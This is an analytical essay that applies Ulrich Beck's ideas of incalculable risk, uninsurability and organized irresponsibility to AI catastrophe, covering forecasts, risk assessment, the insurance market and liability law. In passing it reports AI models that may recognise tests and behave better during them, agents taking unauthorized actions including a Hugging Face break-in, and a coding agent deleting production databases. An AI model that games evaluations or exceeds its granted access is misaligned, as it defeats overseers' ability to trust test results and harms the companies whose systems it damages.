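Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. Superforecasters gave an AI system about a 2% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, but fast progress does not by itself make extinction more likely.

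The institute now runs a standing panel, which it surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, under a definition that requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. If the two groups still disagree about extinction as they did in 2022, it is probably not because they disagree about when AGI will arrive.

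Most of these answers fall between 0.01% and 10%. If a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss would be between 800,000 and 800 million deaths, or about 11,000 to 11 million a year until 2100. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, so the expected annual toll from AI is between about a hundredth of that and nine times that, a range too wide to be of much use in setting a government budget.

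Averaging the estimates does not help much. Someone who considers 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally likely to be right gets an average of about 2.8%, nearly all of it from the 10%. In the contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, but warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

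The example also shows that one of Beck's two conditions can hold without the other. The harm from extinction has an exact upper limit if one counts only the living, but the probability is missing. Beck's point about boundless damage fits lesser disasters better, such as a slow corruption of public records by faulty AI systems, where nobody could say when the damage had ended. It also applies to extinction if one also counts everyone who might otherwise have been born. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that reasoning to Pascal's wager, since a large enough loss will outweigh everything else however small its probability.

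### Whether governments should rely on the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should disregard estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a skeptic by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory, or a record of accurate forecasts, and that people forecasting AI catastrophe have none of these.

People have compared an AI catastrophe to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can learn little from them about whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or keep control of it. Beck's demand for comparable past cases is still too strict, because a good physical theory can sometimes substitute for them. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that destroyed a civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how the frequency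 falls as the size rises. There is no comparable theory of how companies, governments and AI models will behave.

The essay's most original argument is about track records. It involves two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that it reports 1% for anything less likely, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Forecasting contests score people by comparing their probabilities with what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A habit of overstating very small risks is therefore practically impossible to detect from scores. Guessing high is also safer than guessing low, because a forecaster who gives zero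 to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule.

They also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers. They are concerned with legitimacy as well as accuracy, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and an expert's intuition is a weak one. They want governments to adopt measures that would help even if the danger is negligible, and to reject limits on AI development.

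The academic literature gives them some support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that calculated probabilities were very common, while almost no paper considered practical conditions such as the supply of chips. They argue that figures make speculation seem objective and make the people who use them look like experts. Their sample ends in September 2024 and excludes the blogs and unreviewed papers where much of the debate takes place, so it is better evidence about journals than about the field as a whole.

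A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the good objection that uncertainty weakens the case against restricting AI development as well as the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor assert that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which is itself an estimate of something they say nobody can estimate.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) makes a more general case for using rough numbers. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophe of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions and two were lost, or about 1 in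 68. The engineers' estimate was close, although it did not come from a large statistical trial. Price concedes that the *Challenger* engineers had designed the part they were worried about, and that nobody knows future AI systems that well.

As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly 1 in 10 million flights. The median superforecaster's 0.38% is about 38,000 times higher. A risk per flight is not really comparable with a risk per century, but the gap is so wide that the mismatch hardly matters.

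Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a huge disaster with a tiny probability. He replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This reply is weak because it relies on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. A better reply is that nobody has shown the probability to be tiny. Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger also needs an estimate of its probability, and has no better way of getting one.

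The disagreement is largely about whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's observation that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the court's standard because restrictions take away freedom, while Price applies the emergency room's. It seems reasonable to me to follow Price on whether to investigate a danger and Narayanan and Kapoor on whether to ban something, since an investigation does much less harm than a ban if the alarm proves false. Compulsory testing, or a short delay before a release, falls somewhere in between.

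### Building an estimate from parts

Engineers can also estimate the chance of a disaster that has not happened through probabilistic risk assessment. They break the disaster into a chain of smaller failures, estimate how often each one occurs, and combine the rates. The best-known early example is the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In January 1979, after a critical review, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small coolant leak and mistakes by the operators. The study had identified both as major contributors to risk, so its account of how accidents could happen was more useful than its overall risk figure.

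*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M., 2025) proposes a version of the method for AI. Assessors look for the pathways by which a system could cause harm, assign each a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. A software tool combines the results into a report card. This makes disagreements easier to settle, because two assessors can find the step on which they differ. But where no failure data exist, assessors still have to choose the bands by judgment, and their errors can multiply across the steps of a pathway. If an assessor underestimates the likelihood of each of five steps by a factor of three, the result is too low by a factor of 243.

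Testing can supply some of the missing rates, but ruling out rare failures takes a great many tests. If a model fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance that 1,000 independent tests show no failure is (1 − *p*) to the power of 1,000, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%. So 1,000 clean tests show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If people use the model a million times a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be zero, but showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests. Some failures, such as a bad recipe, are only a nuisance, but giving someone usable instructions for a pathogen even once could lead to disaster.

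The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Asking the same question a thousand times reveals little about other questions. The problem is worse if a model can recognize tests and behaves differently during them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, so the results did not show how much the cars polluted on the road. An AI model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, if training rewards good behavior mainly in situations that look like tests. A thousand clean results would then show only that the model behaves well when it recognizes a test, and another million would not lower the upper limit on its failure rate in ordinary use.

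OpenAI evidently considers this a practical problem. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company's September 2026 guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and to set levels at which such recognition blocks further progress.

The guidelines are a step towards what engineers call a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer can make such an argument without estimating the probability of the end of the world, by giving evidence for a narrower claim, for example that a model in training cannot reach the internet. This partly answers Beck, because a developer that confines a model restores some of the limits on damage that he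 thought were missing.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the guidelines require another member of staff to write a dissent with a separate risk assessment. The team must answer it, and any of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

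The November document also describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may still prevent harm. How much protection they provide together again depends on whether they fail independently. If each layer missed one dangerous action in 100 and the failures were independent, only one action in 100 million would get past all four. But if the layers tended to miss the same actions, the figure could be close to one in 100. OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in showed why it should not rely on isolated test environments alone.

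### What testers can measure

Testers can measure some abilities quite well. In a typical cyber task, they set up a computer system with a known weakness and see whether the model breaks in. For a broader measure, the "time horizon", METR records how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The time horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026.

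METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached about that level. In March 2026 it also corrected its statistical method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure does not mean that anyone can safely leave the model to work alone for two days.

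InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes an OpenAI proposal to base industry-wide capability limits partly on another measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

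Even with perfect measurements of models' abilities, most of the work of estimating the probability of a catastrophe would remain. That probability also depends on what models tend to do outside tests, who gets access to them, how well hospitals, banks and governments defend themselves, and whether people notice early trouble and stop. Testers can study some of this in limited settings. For example, AISI counted unauthorized actions in its July tests, but that count does not give a rate for other models, tasks or conditions.

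### The hazard or our knowledge of it

Some of this ignorance will probably shrink. Testers can write longer tasks and run more of them, and researchers may find reliable ways to tell when a model has recognized a test. Narayanan and Kapoor claim less than Beck does on this point. They say they have no objection in principle to putting probabilities on unique events, but they object that today's estimates lack evidence. They accept that this could change, though they do not expect it to.

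Another reader of their essay raised a difficulty that looks more permanent. The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on what people do about it, and there is no natural baseline to start from. Scientists can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes, and they can project emissions without new climate policies. With AI, nobody can say what "doing nothing" would mean, because making a system do what its users want is part of making a product that sells. Even a company with no interest in preventing catastrophe would do some of the work that prevents one.

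Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe can change the outcome. If an estimate of 10% led governments to impose strict controls, and the controls worked, the estimate would then be too high. Forecasters cannot find a single fixed probability, even with better instruments, if the probability depends on how people respond to their findings. They can still estimate the chance of a disaster within ten years if companies carry on as they are, and compare it with the chance if companies adopt a particular safeguard. These estimates would be rough too, but a government choosing between policies needs the comparison more than an overall number.

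Incalculability therefore comes partly from gaps in present knowledge and partly from the hazard itself. Failure rates and abilities are hard to calculate mostly because of gaps in knowledge, although developers keep replacing the models that testers have just measured. The overall probability of catastrophe is hard to calculate largely because of the hazard itself, which depends on decisions that people have not yet made. Beck was right that nobody can calculate this probability as an actuary calculates house fires, but the boundless damage he emphasized is not the main reason. The same difficulty affects much older dangers, including the European war that Keynes had in mind in 1937.

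## Uninsurability: the test of where private insurance ends

It is hard to settle by argument whether a hazard is calculable, but Beck proposed a test based on the insurance market. In a 1992 article in *Theory, Culture & Society*, he argued that a society becomes a risk society when private insurers refuse to cover the hazards it produces. His main example was nuclear power. Engineers told the public that a serious accident was practically impossible, but insurance companies, which had money at stake and no particular sympathy with protesters, would not cover the full cost of one. Beck later wrote, more mildly, that insurance was "no longer fully functional" for the new risks.

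### What an insurer needs

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year. It expects 10 fires. If the fires are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3.2 fires, so a year with more than 20 is very rare. With a million houses, the insurer expects 1,000 fires and the standard deviation is about 32. The standard deviation has fallen from about 32% of expected claims to about 3%, which is why insurers like large pools.

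Now suppose that the 10,000 houses stand on one floodplain, and that a flood destroys all of them once in 1,000 years on average. The expected loss is still 10 houses a year, but the insurer receives no claims in almost every year and then 10,000 at once. At $300,000 a house, the average loss is $3 million a year, yet the insurer must have $3 billion available when the flood comes. Insuring more houses on the same floodplain increases the sum it needs.

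An insurer needs a rough idea of the expected loss, claims that are mostly independent, and a worst case it can survive. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, add three more conditions, adapted from Baruch Berliner's 1982 list. The loss must be accidental, both sides must accept the price, and the customer must not be tempted to cause the loss or grow careless about it.

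An insurer may refuse to cover a hazard whose probability it knows exactly, as on a floodplain. A refusal therefore doesn't imply that the hazard is incalculable, though Beck took it as a sign that it was.

### Catastrophes that insurers do cover

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, O'Hare airport in Chicago had $750 million of terrorism cover for $125,000 a year. Afterwards, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2005) report, insurers offered only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year. The price per dollar of cover rose about 276-fold. At the new price, insurers would break even if they paid out in full once every 22 years. In October 2001 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, asked regulators in every state for permission to exclude terrorism.

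Terrorism cover came back, so this is not a clear case for Beck. A law that Congress passed in 2002 requires American insurers to offer it, and the federal government pays most of the insured losses above a threshold. Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, concluded that what happened after 2001 challenges many of Beck's claims about insurability. They also found the system fragile. Insurers can make windfall profits from uncertainty as well as ruinous losses, and their decisions about it can create shortages of cover and shut some customers out. An insurer's refusal to offer cover may therefore reflect its recent losses as much as the hazard.

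Bougen (2003), in *Catastrophe risk*, examined another way of covering disasters: raising money from investors. An insurer sells a catastrophe bond and puts the proceeds in a trust. Investors receive a high rate of interest, but if a specified disaster occurs, they lose some or all of their money, which the insurer uses to pay claims. Bougen asked how coherent and sustainable such arrangements were. In a later article in *The Open Law Journal*, Bougen complained that scholars of terrorism cover had largely ignored the legislators who made it possible.

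Legislators also made nuclear cover possible. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers now cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident at an American reactor, and the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe the government as the third layer. Strictly, the Act limits the industry's liability at that point and commits Congress only to consider what further help victims need. Trout and colleagues think the arrangement gave private insurers the confidence to carry more of the risk than they otherwise would have. (Their lead author works for a company that develops AI insurance, so he has an interest in such examples.)

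### Whether any danger is uninsurable in itself

Followers of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how authorities govern people, have a more basic objection. François Ewald, Foucault's former assistant, wrote in "Insurance and Risk" (1991), "Nothing is a risk in itself; there is no risk in reality." He meant that risk is a way of treating events. Courts used to decide whether an injury at work was a misfortune or somebody's fault. When insurers and officials began counting injuries across thousands of workers, an injury became a regular cost of industry, and a French law of 1898 made employers pay compensation regardless of fault. On this view, a danger becomes insurable when people build the institutions to insure it.

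The sociologist Mitchell Dean criticized Beck for treating calculability as a property of the hazard. Dean saw risk as a family of techniques, including insurance, for making the world calculable enough to act on. The criminologist Pat O'Malley emphasized how often people govern uncertainty by judgment and rules of thumb, without statistics. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London insured voyages this way in the eighteenth century.

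Trout and colleagues don't discuss Ewald, but they give an example that supports him, in which an institution made a danger smaller as well as easier to measure. In the 1970s, insurers were sharply raising malpractice premiums for American anesthesiologists. The profession and its insurers began to pool their confidential claims, study what had gone wrong, and promote safer practices, with premium discounts of 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and premiums eventually fell too.

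Beck could reply that the need for a state backstop supports his point. His test concerns private insurance, and private insurers resumed covering terrorism and began covering nuclear power only after governments agreed to take the worst losses or limited how much could be claimed. Ordinary American home insurance still excludes nuclear accidents. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion and many times what the American scheme would pay. The reply seems right for the largest losses. Even Ewald, whom Beck followed on precaution, thought that compensation fails where harm is irreversible.

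But this reply weakens Beck's argument, because it makes the test apply to much older dangers. Most American insurers stopped offering flood cover after the Mississippi flood of 1927, and the federal government has sold it since 1968. Insurers have also long excluded war. If a need for state support marks the entry into risk society, then building on a floodplain was always enough to enter it. The test is better evidence of who will pay for a disaster than of the kind of society that produced it.

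### The market for AI cover

Most insurance against harm from AI is accidental, provided by ordinary policies that don't mention AI and so don't exclude it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Trout and colleagues say that in March 2026 it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, and nobody had priced it.

Insurers have begun to close this gap. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which had sought the terrorism exclusion in 2001, issued optional exclusions for generative AI. The broader standard form, CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury involving generative AI from a company's general liability policy. The form defines generative AI as any machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by the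 American insurance agents' association Big “I”. This definition covers practically every chatbot and agent.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for such policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. This figure counts filings with regulators, and an insurer may file an exclusion without using it. AIG told the Illinois regulator it had no plans to implement the exclusions it requested, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. In July an executive who had helped write the standard forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

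Many cyber insurers, by contrast, now state explicitly that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 of it available for AI. Insurers also tend to write these policies on the assumption that there is an intruder, but in April 2026 a coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted the production databases in nine seconds using access that the company had given it.

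The agent incidents of summer 2026 made this problem more pressing. Cyber insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley began reviewing whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker under their policies, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. In *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), which considered the July break-in at Hugging Face, the British law firm Stewarts thought a victim's cyber policy could well pay, since such policies usually cover unauthorized access whoever or whatever is responsible, and few cyber insurers had adopted AI exclusions. The company operating the agents might have more trouble claiming for its liability to others. Whether thousands of agent actions count as one event or many could also matter a lot, because it determines how many deductibles the customer pays and how much the insurer owes.

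A few insurers sell policies for AI. Munich Re has covered the declining accuracy of AI models since 2018 and now offers limits of up to $50 million. Armilla, a specialist, tests a customer's models before covering them, but Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that it avoids medical diagnosis and mental health. One would expect this kind of institution-building from Ewald's argument, with tests of the model replacing a claims history. Trout and colleagues believe that large businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

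Much less insurance is available to AI developers. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the matter said the figure was significantly lower. *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (Dey, 2025) reports that OpenAI had also discussed setting up a "captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive is a sensible way to set money aside, but it leaves the risk with the company, so it does not count as private insurance for Beck's purposes.

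George Lewin-Smith of the insurer Testudo said in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that by October 2026 the largest developers were willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". In its IPO filing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers' refusal to cover nuclear power contradicted that industry's assurances, but on AI Anthropic and the insurers agree, so the refusal does not expose a false promise.

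Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an error by one AI provider that led to thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of business use of AI models, so many of the insurers' customers are exposed to the same failure. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that this concentration was the only really new obstacle to insurability. They relied on insurers' public statements about their policies, which may differ from what the insurers would pay.

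### A trillion-dollar loss

Suppose an AI disaster caused $1 trillion of damage. That figure is large but not absurd, since Trout and colleagues put American losses from COVID-19 at about $20 trillion. In October 2025 OpenAI had roughly $60 billion in investor funds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. If it still had all of that and its insurers paid the full $300 million, victims would receive about 6% of their losses. OpenAI has raised and spent a great deal since then, but its stock market value would help little, because investors would be unlikely to pay the old price for a company that had just caused such a disaster.

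Reinsurers, which insure insurers, provide much of the money for very large disasters. Aon estimated their combined global capital at about $735 billion in mid-2025. If reinsurers and OpenAI paid out every dollar they had, about $205 billion of the damage would still be uncovered. No reinsurer would agree to this in advance, since it needs the same capital for hurricanes and earthquakes. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. With $50 billion from insurers and $60 billion from the developer, 89% of victims' losses would still be uncompensated.

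Even so, the expected loss may be quite affordable. If the $1 trillion disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year. But investors who covered it with catastrophe bonds would have to lock up the full $1 trillion. If they wanted to earn 5 percentage points a year more than on a safe investment, the cover would cost $50 billion a year, 50 times the expected loss. The loss would therefore not be privately insurable even if everyone agreed on its probability, so developers' failure to find such cover is weak evidence for Beck's claim that nobody can calculate the risk.

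### Making developers pay in advance

Several proposals would make developers bear more of this cost before a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends compulsory cover only for the few frontier developers, and only for specific catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure. The developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did, or a group of insurers could share the risk. The proposal rules out captives, insurers owned by the single company they cover, because the largest firms would then be insuring themselves. If the five main American developers together matched the $13 billion that the nuclear industry shares, each would owe $2.6 billion, which seems manageable, but to cover a trillion dollars, each would owe $200 billion. A mutual might do more good by inspecting its members, since each would have a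 strong interest in the others' safety.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the state the insurer. Every developer training a model above a certain size would pay the government a fee based on the model's estimated risk. The government would put a value on each kind of disaster and ask experts, including the developers, how likely it was. To encourage honesty, it would pay most for answers that were more common than the respondents had predicted. If they expected 10% of their colleagues to call a risk high and 25% did, those 25% would earn a bonus. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee, so that the developer can't lower the fee by understating the risk.

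The method may well draw out honest opinions about the risk, but they would not amount to knowledge. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ by about as much as 0.01% and 10%, which for a trillion-dollar disaster imply fees of $100 million and $100 billion. Trout also describes the scheme as a tax on harm to others. That seems the better description, and a tax can be worth having even if its rate is only roughly right. He would spend some of the money on safety research, with larger matching grants for projects that several developers support.

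The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using the courts instead. If an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been part of an uninsurable disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that disaster. Suppose an accident costs $10 million and reveals that the developer had run a 1 in 100,000 risk of a trillion-dollar loss. The expected loss from that risk is another $10 million, so the developer would pay $20 million. It would pay before a disaster that could bankrupt it or leave no court able to collect. Trout objects that this use of punitive damages is unprecedented and may be unconstitutional, that warning accidents may be rare, and that juries would be guessing at the probabilities. The last objection also applies to Trout's own scheme, although the experts it surveys would at least guess more consistently than juries.

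### Which AI harms pass the test

Ordinary mistakes by AI systems pass Beck's test. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline had to honor it, and an insurer could pay for thousands of such errors a year. A deleted database would pass too, once insurers write policies that cover damage done without an intruder. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google over false statements in an AI search summary. That exceeds Munich Re's limit for an AI policy but is well within what Kalinich says insurers can absorb. Using data they call noisy, Trout and colleagues estimate that recorded incidents per use of frontier AI fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, but the worst individual losses rose.

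A fault in an AI model that thousands of companies share is a borderline case for private insurance. Insurers can cover some of the damage if they limit what each customer may claim. The insurance market withstood the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update disabled computers around the world and caused tens of billions of dollars in American losses. Still, many insurers are likely to exclude such events until someone creates an insurance pool for them.

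A pandemic started with a model's help, a long collapse of the power grid, or a system that escapes human control would be privately uninsurable, because the loss could far exceed what insurers can pay. A government might still compensate the survivors of some of these disasters, as it might after a nuclear accident. Trout concedes that even the state could not pay after human extinction, so a fee could only encourage more care beforehand.

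## Organized irresponsibility: why nobody answers for a hazard

When no insurer will cover a loss, the victims can still try to make whoever caused it pay. Beck thought they would usually fail with the gravest modern hazards. He called this organized irresponsibility, in which law and institutions work as designed but nobody can hold anyone to account for a hazard. The phrase is the subtitle of his 1988 book *Gegengifte* ("Antidotes"), published in English in 1995 as *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*.

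*Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era* (Galantino, 2022) divides responsibility into attributability, which means that a harm can be traced to somebody's action, and accountability, which means that the person or organization behind it can be made to answer for it. Beck's polluters escaped responsibility mainly because nobody could trace the harm to them. In the AI incidents of 2026, the harm was fairly easy to trace, but it was hard to make anyone answer for it.

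### How everyone can obey the rules

To award damages, a court usually needs an identifiable defendant, proof that the defendant's conduct caused the injury, and a rule or standard of care that the defendant broke. These requirements work when a driver runs over a pedestrian, but they work badly for air pollution, because smoke from many chimneys mixes before anyone breathes it, the illness may take decades to appear, and every factory may have stayed within its permit. Beck (1991), in *Politik in der Risikogesellschaft*, compares the existing rules to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airliner. He calls the outcome legalized, normal poisoning. Officials set the limits too high or set none at all, and the injured have to prove causation even though nobody could.

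More regulation does not necessarily help. Beck pointed out that environmental laws multiply as the environment deteriorates, yet no institution seems to be responsible for the result. An agency that enforces the limit for one chemical has done its job once every factory complies, even if the combined emissions harm people downwind.

Beck divided environmental conflict into two stages. In the first, campaigners have to show that a danger exists. He thought that West German campaigners had won this argument by the mid-1980s, when every political party had taken up their cause. In the second, people argue about attribution, meaning who caused which damage and who should pay, and further frightening reports do little to settle that. AI seems to have reached the second stage quickly, since its main developers already agree that the technology may be catastrophic.

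### Ten firms and one injury

Suppose ten firms sell equal amounts of the same chemical, and it injures 1,000 people, each of whom loses $1 million. Each injury comes from a single batch, but nobody can tell which firm made it. For any one victim, the probability that a given firm caused the injury is 10%. American and English civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely than not to be true, meaning a probability above 50%, and German courts generally require more. So the victim loses against each of the ten firms. The firms pay nothing, even though they have certainly caused $1 billion of harm between them.

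The same standard can also be too harsh. If one firm had 60% of the market, it would more likely than not be the source of each injury, so it would owe the whole billion, including the 40% that its competitors caused.

Responsibility is also hard to assign when many contributions combine to cause a harm. Suppose ten factories each discharge 10 units of waste a day into a river, as their permits allow, and the water makes people ill once it carries 80 units. The river carries 100, so if any one factory had closed, it would still have carried 90 and the same people would have fallen ill. Courts ordinarily ask whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and here it would have, whichever factory the victims sue.

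Judges have found ways around both problems. In 1948 the Supreme Court of California heard the case of a man shot in the eye by one of two hunters, both of whom had fired carelessly in his direction. Each was 50% likely to have fired the shot, which falls short of "more likely than not". The court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. When defendants are jointly liable in this way, the victim can collect the full sum from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

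With ten firms, or two hundred, it seems unfair to make one pay for everything. In 1980 the same court considered DES, a drug given to pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters many years later. The daughters could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken, so the court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. In the example, each firm would pay $100,000 to each victim, or $100 million altogether, which is about as much harm as it did.

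In 1920, a Minnesota court considered a case in which a railroad's fire had merged with another fire and burned a man's property. The court held that the railroad was liable if its fire had been a substantial factor in the damage, even though the other fire might have done the same damage alone. Philosophers have a more exact version of this rule, which Utrecht University's *Actual Causation & Responsibility* calls the NESS test. A factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Any eight of the ten factories suffice to make the river dangerous, and each factory is necessary to any set of eight that includes it, so all ten are causes.

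Although causation is all or nothing, responsibility can come in degrees. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004 that a factor's degree of responsibility be 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. Two other factories would have to close before a given factory's discharge became decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1/3. The ten factories' degrees add up to more than three, so a judge could not use them to divide the damages. But each factory still bears some responsibility, which makes "it would have happened anyway" a weaker defense than it sounds.

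Strict liability also frees the victim from having to show that the defendant did anything wrong, but the victim still has to prove causation. Beck complained that Germany's genetic engineering law promised liability without fault and then left the burden of proof on the injured. The German legal scholar Teubner argues in *Unsichtbare Cupola* that the newer doctrines use phrases such as "probabilistic causation", which emphasize each firm's own contribution and conceal that the court is attributing the harm to a group. If he is right, market-share liability is closer to a compulsory insurance pool than to a finding of guilt.

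These doctrines weaken any claim that the law cannot cope with hazards that many parties help cause. This would not have troubled Beck much, because he thought rules produce irresponsibility and other rules could correct it. Like Ewald, he took the nineteenth-century industrial accident as his precedent. Science could not settle whether the worker, the engineer or the employer had caused it, so political struggle and legislation settled who would pay. Beck wanted similar changes for environmental harm, including a shift in the burden of proof, and he thought small amendments to liability law could have large effects because they would apply everywhere for a long time.

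Market-share liability would work poorly for AI, however. The DES pills were chemically the same, so a company's share of sales was a reasonable estimate of its share of the harm. AI models differ in how safe they are. If ten developers had to pay for a cyberattack that couldn't be traced to a particular model, and each paid in proportion to its number of users, the careful developers would be subsidizing the others.

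### What the idea does not mean

Organized irresponsibility differs from the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980. In Thompson's problem, so many officials contribute to a government's decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. That problem arises inside one organization, and a good investigation can often solve it by finding out who signed what. In the case of Beck's ten factories, an investigator could read every file and still find no one who broke a rule.

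The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote in 2004 of a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn from experience. If their makers cannot predict or control what the machines will do, it seems unjust to blame them for the result. The technology creates this gap, whereas Beck's chimneys were entirely predictable. The gap also looks narrower when we consider the decision to use the machine. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that a human supervisor cannot justify an output that nobody understands, but notes that people can still explain why they used the system, which is often what a victim wants to know.

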